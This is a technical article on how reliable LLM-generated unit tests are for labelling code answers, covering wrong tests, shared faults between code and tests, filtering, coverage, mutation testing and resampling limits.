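A developer can also give some tests more weight than others. Sun and colleagues hold out one test at a time, rank the answers by the remaining tests, and give the held-out test more weight if the answers that pass it tend to rank higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 200 answers and 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. A single answer was correct 68.4% of the time. Choosing the answer that passed the most tests raised this to 80.5%, and their best weighting raised it to 84.1%. But on the 14 MBPP problems where the average vote was lowest, no method they compared solved more than one. The weighting relies on the other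 tests being right on the whole, which wasn't the case for those problems.

Harder problems call for more tests, since each test is less likely to expose the bug. When compute is limited, a developer can train a small classifier to predict difficulty from a language model's internal activations, then generate more tests for the problems where they should help most. This makes sense for moderately hard problems, but on the hardest ones the extra tests may be wasted because the model writing them can no longer work out the correct outputs.

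*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, found that test writing and direct prediction of correctness both perform poorly on harder problems. Combining generated tests with a model's implicit judgement of the code consistently did better than either method. The paper also found that a model writes more accurate and varied test suites when it can see the tests it has already written than when it writes each one independently. Seeing the earlier tests presumably helps the model avoid repeating them.

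Better inputs can also reduce the number needed. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that adding random inputs is a very inefficient way to choose between contest programs, and instead trained an agent to look for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs.

### Results with models from 2026

Recent models can write test inputs that catch almost as many wrong programs as the tests a programming contest uses. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding agents on 106 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last in two agent programs. Each agent saw the problem statement and one correct human solution, and the researchers scored up to 50 of its inputs per problem. The agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of 26,682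 submissions that AtCoder had rejected for reasons other than slowness alone. AtCoder's own tests caught 93.6% under the same conditions, and the same number of random inputs caught about 83%.

Much of this success seems to come from letting the model run its tests and revise them. On a set of 62 wrong programs for recent Codeforces problems, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 90.3%. The same model caught 66.5% when it had to write its inputs in a single response, without seeing execution results. Mixing inputs from four such responses, while keeping the total at 50 inputs, raised this to 79.0%. The agent also used more computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the feedback.

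The expected outputs in these experiments came from accepted human solutions, so the results provide little evidence about labels for a prompt that nobody has solved. They do give an idea of how often official verdicts are wrong. Xie and colleagues checked 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted, and one agent's tests showed that 589 of them (2.9%) were wrong. A suite that rejected all 589 could have a TPR of at most 97.1% when scored against AtCoder's verdicts, even if it never rejected a correct program.

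Models differ much more when they also have to work out what correct code should do. *QTestBench* (2026) measured this on programs for quantum computers. Gemini 3 Pro's tests accepted 96% of the correct code, Claude Opus 4.6's 88% and GPT-5.4's 83%, but DeepSeek V3.2's accepted only 42% and Qwen3-Coder's 37%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall because its tests also caught 80% of the bugs that models had made. If both rates held on the same set of programs, its $J$ would be about 0.68, close to the made-up suite's 0.7. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* reports a similar spread in ordinary unit testing, with failure rates of 13.4% for GPT-5.4's tests and 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B's. A suite is therefore not necessarily reliable just because a recent model wrote it.

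### When the method works

The measurements suggest four conditions for good labels. First, the prompt has to specify the behaviour clearly enough that a test writer can work out the expected output and a correct program can't reasonably return anything else. Contest statements usually meet this condition, and most of the best results come from them, but Xie and colleagues still excluded 7 of 48 recent Codeforces problems because they had several right answers or needed a special judging program. Ordinary prompts leave more unspecified. For example, the prompt for the task of finding the second-largest value never mentions text. Answer A sorts the values, so it would pass a test that uses a list of words, but an equally good program that starts its comparison from negative infinity would fail.

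The program should also return the same result each time it runs. Quantum programs often don't, because measuring the same state twice can give different outcomes. The same problem arises with code that depends on random numbers, the current time or a network. A test can sometimes check a property instead of an exact output, such as whether a shuffled list has the same elements as the original. This would not show whether every order is equally likely. Testing that would take many runs and a statistical threshold, and a correct program would occasionally fail.

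When code has a small interface, a test has fewer ways to fail before it checks any logic. The easiest case is a single function with plain inputs and outputs. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) looked at classes, which bundle several functions with shared data, so a test has to create an object and call its functions in a sensible order. GPT-5.2 produced a suite that ran for 78% of the classes when it reasoned first and for 46% when it didn't. The figures were 67% and 58% for Claude Opus, and 7% and 11% for DeepSeek's two models. Human-written suites ran for 82%, so part of the difficulty lies in the classes or the set-up. Larger suites did not necessarily find more faults.

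Finally, the test writer should be able to solve the task, or come close. A model can write useful tests for a task that it sometimes gets wrong, because working out the answer for one small input by hand is often easier than writing a program that handles every input. But in *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was significantly worse at writing correct tests for MBPP than at writing correct programs for the same problems. Ficek and colleagues found that models that solve more HumanEval and MBPP problems generally write better tests for them, and that every model they tried wrote worse tests when its prompt included a possibly wrong solution, even when the prompt warned against relying on it. So, as with patches, it is safer for the model to write the tests before it sees any candidate solution.

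## When the tests themselves are wrong

A single wrong test can make a correct program fail, so the developer loses a preference label or gets a reversed one. Wrong tests are hard to spot in an outcome matrix because most programs fail them, just as most fail a correct test of a difficult case.

### How a test comes to reject correct code

Some wrong tests are slips. In the second-largest-value task, the model predicted 2 for `[2, 2]` even though the prompt stated the rule about distinct values. The model would probably get it right on a second attempt.

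Writing the tests more carefully doesn't help when the prompt is ambiguous, as with the request for `fib` that didn't say where the sequence starts. The test writer has to pick one reading, and if it picks the wrong one, the program that the user wanted fails the tests.

Sometimes the user would accept more than one result but the test accepts only one. These two programs both return the longest word in a list:

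```python
def longest(words):            # returns "cat" for ["cat", "dog"]
    return max(words, key=len)

def longest(words):            # returns "dog" for ["cat", "dog"]
    return sorted(words, key=len)[-1]
```

When a task asks for the longest word and two words tie, a test that expects only `"cat"` favours the program that returns it over one that returns the other, equally correct word. A checker that accepts any word of the maximum length would solve this, but the test writer has to anticipate ties to write one.

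A test can also require a detail that isn't in the prompt. If the prompt specifies only that `mean([])` should raise a `ValueError`, a test that also checks for the message "list is empty" fails a program whose message is "no values given".

Human-written tests have these faults too, even after careful review. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, it did this partly because the original tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported issue. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers then examined each of the 138 remaining tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%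 of these tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention in 18.8%.

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail before the tests check their behaviour. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a SymPy function, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

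OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, 82 of the 500, or about 16%, would be flawed. These tests can also reward memory. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. In a preference pair, a test like this would favour a program whose author had seen the original fix over an equally good one.

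### The oracle problem

In software testing, the oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is right. Reliable oracles are hard to find, which is known as the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues surveyed it in 2015, before language models could write useful tests. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. To tell that false is the right output for 1900, a tester has to know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. For most programs, nobody has the right answers in advance. A correct program would supply them, but a developer who had one could compare the candidate programs with it directly.

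Testers have partial ways around this. One is a metamorphic relation, which compares two runs of the same program, so the tester doesn't need to know what either should return. In the second-largest task, adding another copy of a value already in the list should not change the result. Answer B, which doesn't remove duplicates, returns 3 for `[4, 3]` and 4 for `[4, 3, 4]`, so it must be wrong on at least one of them. Subtracting 3 from every value should lower the result by 3. Answer C returns 1 for `[1, 2]` and `None` for `[-2, -1]`, so it fails this check.

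These relations remove the risk of mispredicting an output, but the test writer still has to derive them from the prompt. A test writer who overlooked the word "distinct" would not propose the first relation and might propose its opposite. Relations also miss some faults, since a program that always returned `None` for lists of numbers would pass the first.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* argues that how much to trust a verdict depends on what can be cited to support it. Just over half of the methods it reviews reach a verdict without any specification. A developer could apply this idea to individual tests by asking the model to quote the part of the prompt that supports each expected output. The word "distinct" supports T3. Nothing in the prompt would support a test of how the function handles a list of words, so the developer could drop that test or leave it to a judge.

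### Mistakes that code and tests share

If the same model writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can appear in both, so agreement between them is good evidence only if their mistakes are unrelated.

Engineers faced a similar question decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. It was expensive, so it was mostly used in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the approach again.

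The method relies on programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs.

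Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a gap in the students' knowledge of geometry, because the specification was clear.

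Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. The original paper covers a single small problem, so its numbers don't apply to language models. But two answers from one model probably have more in common than programs by two students, because both answers come from the same training.

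Knight and Leveson also warned against a practice that closely resembles today's test filters. Some engineers proposed running two versions of a program on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed, so they wouldn't have to work out the right answers. This hides the faults that both versions share. The researchers suggested that debugging may remove mostly the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones behind. Filtering generated tests could have the same effect.

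### Tests written after the code

A model is even more likely to repeat a mistake if it sees the faulty code before writing the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three benchmarks. The researchers dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the official tests, and kept the hardest remaining wrong program for each task. They counted a fault as detected if a generated test failed on the wrong program and passed on the reference solution.

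Fault detection was 25% when the model wrote its tests in a fresh session from the task description alone, and about 14% when it wrote them after the faulty program in the same conversation. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, October 2026) cites the same drop, but it takes the figures from this July study, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

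Konstantinou and colleagues also gave models the code in a fresh session. Adding the faulty program to the description lowered fault detection by 13.2 percentage points on average. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered it by only another 1.9 points, which suggests that the models mostly followed the code once they had it. Asking them to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests didn't bring detection back to the level reached with the description alone. With the self-checking prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

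The most likely cause is the tests' expected outputs. Tests written from the description alone often reached the faulty behaviour less than the others did, but they identified it as wrong more often. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found the same weakness in tests for 6,066 hard-to-find faults. For 32% to 39% of the faults, their suites included an input that made the faulty program's output differ from the reference's. The suites detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because the tests rarely contained the right output.

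Tests that detect few faults produce few labels, but a test that copies a fault does more harm. Charoosaei and colleagues call a test fault-enforcing if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct version. They inserted small faults into 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them. In one case, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

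| Project | Tests that reveal the fault | Tests that enforce it | Average vote for the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 2.6% | 16.9% | −0.14 |
| Qiskit | 2.4% | 8.4% | −0.06 |
| pandas | 4.8% | 16.9% | −0.12 |

The last column, the difference between the first two, is the average vote from Sun and colleagues' analysis. It is negative in all three projects, so a developer who ranked the two versions by such tests would favour the faulty one.

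Part of the problem is that many tools repair or discard any test that fails on the current code, which removes every test that would reveal a fault in it. Charoosaei and colleagues saw fault-revealing tests only because they kept some that still failed after six attempts. A labeller would make the same mistake by writing tests while looking at answer A and keeping only those that A passes. The experiment used artificial faults and a small model, but selecting tests this way would favour A whichever model wrote them.

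A failed test isn't reliable evidence of a bug either. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) took tests that expose 36 real Java bugs, removed the checks and asked two older models to rewrite them. Given the whole faulty class, the models wrote checks that failed on the buggy version 70.8% of the time and passed on the corrected version 58.1% of the time. The checks did both 53.6% of the time, so about a quarter of those that failed on the buggy code didn't pass on the correct code either.

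### How AI-written tests compare with human ones

In August, Leith (2026) reached a much more favourable result in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*. Leith studied a reverse-engineering tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from scratch over several weeks, including 1,423 tests, most of which it added without a direct request. Leith compared these tests with those from Django and pandas, two large projects with mostly human-written tests. For each sampled test, Leith undid the code change that had come with it and checked whether the test then failed. The test failed in 96.6% of cases for Claude, 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for pandas.

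Claude's tests also did about as well as Django's and pandas's when Leith inserted small artificial faults. They caught 53.2% of faults in the lines that the original change had touched, compared with 48.0% for Django's and 45.0% for pandas's. When the faults were spread more widely over the code that each test ran, the figures were 46.3%, 50.0% and 45.7%. Claude's tests did worse in a review of their design, which found moderate flaws in 19.4% of them, compared with 12.9% of Django's and 14.8% of pandas's. Critical flaws were rare in all three.

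These results don't contradict the studies of faulty code, because Leith treated the current code as correct and measured whether a test would detect a later change. A fault-enforcing test would do well by that standard, since it passes on the current code and fails when someone alters the behaviour.

| Study | What the test writer had | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinou and colleagues | The description alone, or a conversation containing faulty code | A test fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference | 25% or about 14% of faults |
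| Charoosaei and colleagues | The faulty code and the change that produced it | As above | 2.4% to 4.8% of tests |
| Leith | A project that the model was developing itself | A test passes on the current code and fails when the change is undone | 96.6% of tests |

Leith's measure is also lenient when a change adds a new function. Undoing the change leaves the test with nothing to call, so the test fails and counts as effective. Seven of Claude's tests had confirmed defects that the design review had flagged, but five of these still counted as effective, three of them for this reason. The same rule applied to the human tests, so the comparison is fair, and it supports using a current model to write tests that protect working code against later damage. But a developer choosing between two new answers has no working code yet and needs tests whose expected outputs are right from the start.

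### What a filter removes

The easiest way to find wrong tests is to run them on a reference solution and discard those that it fails. This helps when the solution is correct, and in *ACECODER* it improved the reward model's choices by one to two and a half points. When the solution is wrong, filtering can be worse than keeping every test. If answer B were the reference for the second-largest task, the filter would discard T3 and keep T5, leaving the suite that made PLUM's rule prefer B to A.

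The benefit therefore depends on how often the reference solution makes the same errors as the tests. Suppose 20% of expected outputs are wrong and the reference solution is wrong on 10% of the inputs. If the errors are independent, and the two outputs match in half of the cases where both are wrong, only 1.4% of the surviving tests are wrong. If every error in the reference solution repeats one in the tests, 11% are wrong. The reference solution is equally accurate in both cases, and the filter looks successful in both because it discards many tests.

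Using several solutions protects against one program's unusual mistake but not against a common one, and it tends to remove the hardest tests. When an input has a yes-or-no answer, two wrong programs always agree. If each solution has a 90% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance, the majority is right 16% of the time, and with 25 solutions this falls to about 2%. The filter then usually discards the correct test and keeps one with the wrong answer. Voting works better on problems with many possible outputs, because wrong programs may disagree with each other and leave the correct ones as the largest group.

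The tests that an agreement filter removes are often the most useful for labelling. If only one answer in ten handles an edge case correctly, a test of that case separates the best answer from the other nine. But a wrong test could also fail nine answers out of ten, and the filter can't distinguish the two. A suite of tests that most answers pass has few obvious errors, but it mainly separates poor programs from average ones. On hard problems, that leaves the choice between a plausible program and a correct one to chance or to the judge.

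Errors in the tests may be one reason why researchers disagree about the value of generated tests. In *CP-AGENT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) filter a contest-programming agent's tests by consensus. They note that extra tests helped one earlier system, AlphaCodium, but not another, MapCoder.

It is safer to treat disagreement as a reason to find a better check. If most solutions fail a test, the developer can run a slow but simple program on a small version of the input, or ask a person. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* suggests trusting an independently developed program most, a comparison among existing programs less, and agreement among one model's own programs least. The better checks take more time and effort, but the developer needs them only for the disputed tests.

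### Making the test writer more independent

A developer can also have a different model write the tests. This should remove mistakes peculiar to the first model, but models learn from much of the same public code and may misread a prompt in the same way. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, all the shared faults they had analysed involved programs from both universities. A much weaker second model may also add more wrong tests than it prevents. Konstantinou and colleagues had each model test its own faulty programs, so their results don't show how much switching models would help.

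The results show that hiding the code helps, and doing so takes almost no extra work. When the researchers made the descriptions of MBPP tasks vaguer in three different ways, tests written from those descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the full description and the code. However, MBPP is an old public set of short exercises, so models may have filled the gaps from memory. A vague request for something new would be a harder trial.

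In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) tried the approach on ten real Java bugs. They described the intended behaviour in plain language and had five models write code to check it without seeing the program. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, gave the intended verdict on 89% of test cases on average. All five models handled a time-zone bug perfectly, but none managed one that involved counting digits to choose a number type. The researchers found no clear link between how ambiguous a description was and how well the models did, but ten bugs are too few to rule one out.

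Developers can also repair existing tests this way. Hamidi and colleagues took inputs for which a faulty program and the reference gave different outputs, and asked a model to work out the expected output from the description alone. This raised fault detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. A labeller without a reference could do the same with inputs for which two candidates give different outputs. The model would have to work out one expected output at a time, without either candidate's output to copy.

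Writing tests from the prompt alone works only if the developer has already specified the signature. Even then, some tests will contain errors that stop them from running. Konstantinou and colleagues let the model repair only compilation errors. A labeller needs the same restriction, because if the model can also revise its expected outputs after seeing a candidate fail, it can change a correct test to match the candidate's mistake.

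## When the tests miss bugs

A correct test can reveal a bug, but passing it shows only that the program works on the input tested. Proving a program correct by testing alone would require running it on every possible input, which is rarely feasible. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. Practical test suites therefore check a small sample of inputs, and a wrong program passes if it fails only on inputs outside that sample.

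### How easily a bug escapes

Suppose a bug affects a fraction $q$ of inputs and a developer draws $n$ test inputs independently at random. Each input misses the bug with probability $1 - q$, so the chance that all of them miss it is

$$P(\text{bug escapes}) = (1 - q)^n.$$

A set of 20 tests has an 82% chance of missing a bug that affects 1% of inputs. Catching that bug with 95% probability takes about 300 tests, and catching one that affects a fraction $q$ of inputs takes about $3/q$. These figures assume independent test inputs, and tests that resemble each other are more likely to miss the bug.

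The fraction $q$ also depends on how the developer draws the inputs. In the second-largest-value task, answer B doesn't remove duplicates, so it fails only when the largest value appears more than once. By default, the example generator draws lists of 200,000 values between minus and plus one billion, and the largest value repeats in about one such list in 20,000. Catching B with 95% probability would take about 60,000 of these lists, while the three-element list in T3 catches it immediately.

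Random inputs are even less useful against the slow tree program described by He and colleagues, which is slow only when the tree is very deep. If a generator attaches each new node to a random earlier one, the chance of getting a single chain is 1 in 362,880 for ten nodes and practically zero for 100,000.

Some widely used datasets have weak tests. He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. For CodeContests, they report that 46% of the passing programs have correct logic but are too slow to pass human-written tests.

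In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured the problem on HumanEval, which had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Their system, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT read each reference solution and write about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then made many more by changing those inputs slightly, such as by adding one to a number or repeating a list item. The reference solutions supplied the expected outputs. This produced the extended suite of about 764 tests per problem that Ficek and colleagues later used in their benchmark.

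GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% with the original tests to 76.2% with the extended ones, so about 14% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. One of ChatGPT's programs was meant to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python. The original tests missed the bug because their numbers happened to come out in order. The extended tests also changed some rankings, with two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT now scoring higher. These models are long out of date, but the result shows that missed bugs can affect comparisons as well as absolute scores.

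### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passing answer is correct. If $p$ is the share of all answers that are correct, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - p)}.$$

With the earlier made-up suite (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2), a passing answer is correct 82% of the time if half of all answers are correct, but only 33% of the time, as calculated earlier, if a tenth are. A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 here. If a tenth of answers are correct, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so a developer who wants passing answers to be correct 90% of the time needs a ratio of 81. With the same TPR, that means an FPR of about 1.1%. Raising the TPR to 1 and leaving the FPR at 0.2 would only increase the ratio from 4.5 to 5.

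Hard prompts also produce more labels that compare two wrong programs. If a tenth of the answers are correct, 81% of random pairs contain two wrong programs. With independent errors, the suite accepts exactly one program in 32% of these pairs and so produces a label. About 66% of all labels compare two wrong programs, and only 33% correctly prefer a correct program to a wrong one. If half of the answers are correct, 16% of labels compare two wrong programs and 73% correctly prefer a correct one to a wrong one. A label between two wrong programs may still favour the one with fewer bugs, but the answer to imitate is wrong.

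Measurements by He and colleagues show the same pattern. They ran several test suites on programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and checked the results against official verdicts. The table gives the share of accepted programs that were correct. Difficulty runs from 1, for beginners, to 7, for national olympiads. TACO is an older dataset of contest problems.

| Tests | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 and above |
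|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 96% | 76% | 54% | 18% |
| HardTests, only inputs that the model typed out | 88% | 44% | 29% | 8% |
| As above, plus random generators | 95% | 53% | 63% | 48% |
| As above, plus generators aimed at flawed programs | 95% | 95% | 71% | 56% |

On the easiest problems, all four suites looked good. On the hardest, 92% of the programs that passed the typed-out inputs were wrong. The generators removed many of these false positives while lowering the average true positive rate by less than one percentage point. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, 82% of those that passed the full suite on the hardest problems were correct, compared with 56% for the small Qwen model. The tests were the same, but GPT-4o probably solved more of the problems, so a pass was better evidence that its program was correct.

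### Why more samples don't fix a weak suite

With best-of-n sampling, a developer can try to make up for a low success rate by generating answers until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives, wrong answers that pass the tests, limit how accurate this method can be.

The ceiling follows from Bayes' rule. On a single task, the first answer to pass is correct with probability $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass})$, however many attempts came before it. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes. With a 10% success rate and the made-up suite, one attempt returns a correct answer 9% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. Ten attempts raise these figures to 32% and 64%, and unlimited attempts to 33% and 67%. A stronger model that solves the task 40% of the time on its first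 attempt would return a correct answer more often than the weaker model could with any number of attempts.

When tasks vary in difficulty, the answers also get less reliable with each attempt, because the model solves most easy tasks early and later attempts go mainly to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this, with values set from the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct answer per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct answer and 25% of the wrong ones. Their formulas give the following results.

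| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The third attempt adds 2.8 points of correct answers and 3.9 points of wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, stopping after two attempts is better, even if computing is free.

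The researchers found the same effect in real samples. They generated at least 200 answers per HumanEval problem, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked the accepted answers with the extended tests. Weaker models' accepted answers were wrong more often. When the researchers set the harm of a wrong answer at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared. The wrong answers that passed the original tests also followed requested rules on naming and layout less often than the correct ones, which might help a judge slightly in telling them apart.

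Humans wrote these tests, and the analysis assumed that the tests never rejected a correct answer. Generated tests sometimes do reject correct answers, which lowers the ceiling further. In the example with a 10% success rate, a TPR of 0.5 instead of 0.9 would lower the ceiling from 33% to 22%.

If a labeller keeps a prompt whenever at least one answer passes every test, as in PLUM, sampling 50 answers instead of 5 adds mostly hard prompts to the dataset, and the chosen answers to those prompts are the least likely to be correct. Methods that compare the answers with each other, such as CodeT, aren't limited in exactly this way because they use more evidence than whether one program passes the tests, but a bug shared by many answers can still lead them to choose a wrong one.

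### Coverage and mutation testing

More samples can't make up for a weak suite, so the developer needs a way to recognize one. The usual measure is coverage. Line coverage counts the lines that the tests run, and the stricter branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision that they reach.

A suite can have full coverage and still miss an obvious bug. This is answer B again:

```python
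def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(xs)
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None
```

T1 (an ordinary list) and T2 (a single value) together run both of B's lines and reach both outcomes of its condition, so B has 100% line and branch coverage. B also passes both tests. Coverage doesn't reveal its bug, which is a missing step, because coverage only measures code that exists.

Using coverage to filter tests can therefore remove useful ones. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Meta's TestGen-LLM keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. If the suite already contained T1 and T2, that rule would reject T3, the test that exposes B, because T3 adds no coverage. The same paper cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that coverage is only weakly related to how many faults a suite detects once suite size is taken into account.

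Mutation testing measures fault detection more directly. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small artificial bug. A test suite kills a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) defines the mutation score as the percentage of mutants killed, leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. In answer A, for example, changing `> 1` to `>= 2` makes an equivalent mutant, because the length of a list is a whole number.

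Four other changes to answer A give these results, with T5 corrected to expect `None`:

| Change to answer A | T1 and T2 | T1 to T5 |
|---|---|---|
| `set(xs)` becomes `xs` | survives | killed |
| `values[-2]` becomes `values[-1]` | killed | killed |
| `> 1` becomes `> 2` | survives | killed |
| `> 1` becomes `!= 1` | survives | survives |
| **Mutation score** | 25% | 75% |

The first mutant is answer B. The last one crashes on an empty list but survives because none of the five tests includes one, which shows that a test with an empty list should be added. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) automates this step by including feedback from mutation testing in the model's prompt. Raising the mutation score this way often raised coverage too.

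But a perfect mutation score doesn't prove much about programs written in a different way. If the developer added a test for the empty list and removed T4, the suite would kill all four mutants. Answer C, which never checks for negative numbers, would still pass every test, because no small change to A produces C's mistake. Mutation testing also needs a correct program to start from, which a labeller with a new prompt doesn't have.

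Liu and colleagues compared these measures as ways to choose a few tests from EvalPlus's extended suite. They added just enough of those tests to the original ones to match the extended suite's branch coverage, to kill the same mutants, or to reject the same wrong programs by other models. The table shows how many programs by two models passed each set of tests.

| Tests used | Tests per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
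|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Chosen for coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Chosen for mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Chosen for other models' wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Full extended suite | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

For GPT-4, the tests chosen for coverage caught only about a fifth of the wrong programs that the original tests had missed. The tests chosen to catch mutants caught 45%, and those chosen to catch other models' wrong programs caught 80%, with only about two more tests per problem. This last set did best presumably because models often make similar mistakes.

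### Searching for an input that breaks a program

Three systems from 2026 look for test inputs by starting from particular programs. One targets a pair of candidates, another a single candidate, and the third a collection of faulty programs.

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* describes an agent that reads the problem and two candidate answers, runs them on trial inputs, and writes a generator for a valid input on which their outputs differ. To choose among 64 answers, the system collects up to 512 such inputs per problem and runs every answer on them. On each input, the answers in the largest group with the same output get a vote. On recent Codeforces problems, a single answer from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was correct 33.2% of the time. Voting on random inputs raised this to 40.1%, and voting on the agent's inputs raised it to 46.4%. The difference was largest on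 hard problems. On the hardest part of one benchmark, a larger model's score rose from 9.9% to 24.7% with random inputs and to 44.0% with the agent's.

An input on which two answers give different outputs doesn't show which answer is right. In one contest problem, the goal is to remove pairs of neighbouring numbers from a list so that the total of the differences within the pairs is as large as possible. Two programs passed all the benchmark's tests, but on a list of seven numbers that the agent found, one returned 159 and the other 167. The second program ignored the rule that the numbers must be neighbours. A vote among 64 answers can often settle such a case, but a labeller with only two answers still has to work out the expected output.

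*CodeHacker* tries to break one program at a time. Its agent reads the program, runs it on small inputs to check for possible bugs, then writes a generator for an input that should make it fail. A trusted solution supplies the expected output. The targets were programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests but were officially judged wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them when it reasoned first, but only 23.8% when it didn't.

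Adding the successful inputs to the suites lowered the FPR from 14.3% to 3.7% on ordinary problems, while the TPR barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.9%. If a tenth of the answers were correct, this would raise the chance that a passing answer is correct from 43% to 74%. The improvement on new programs is probably smaller, because the agent seems to have targeted some of the wrong programs that the researchers used to measure the FPR.

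*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustTests, a system that starts with faulty programs a model writes on purpose. It keeps the programs that pass some of the original tests and fail others, and drops any that repeat the same pattern of passes and failures. The model then writes tests that the reference solution passes and at least one faulty program fails. The system groups these tests by which programs they reject and picks some from each group, so that the suite covers different kinds of mistakes. One weakness is that the system drops faulty programs that pass all the original tests, although their bugs are the kind the new tests need to catch.

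Generating harder tests can also produce more invalid ones. The validator removed about 30% of the generated RobustTests inputs for breaking the problem's rules, but a manual check found that about 10% of the tests it accepted were still invalid. Requiring a perfect score is therefore unsafe, as it is with Jiao and colleagues' voted tests.

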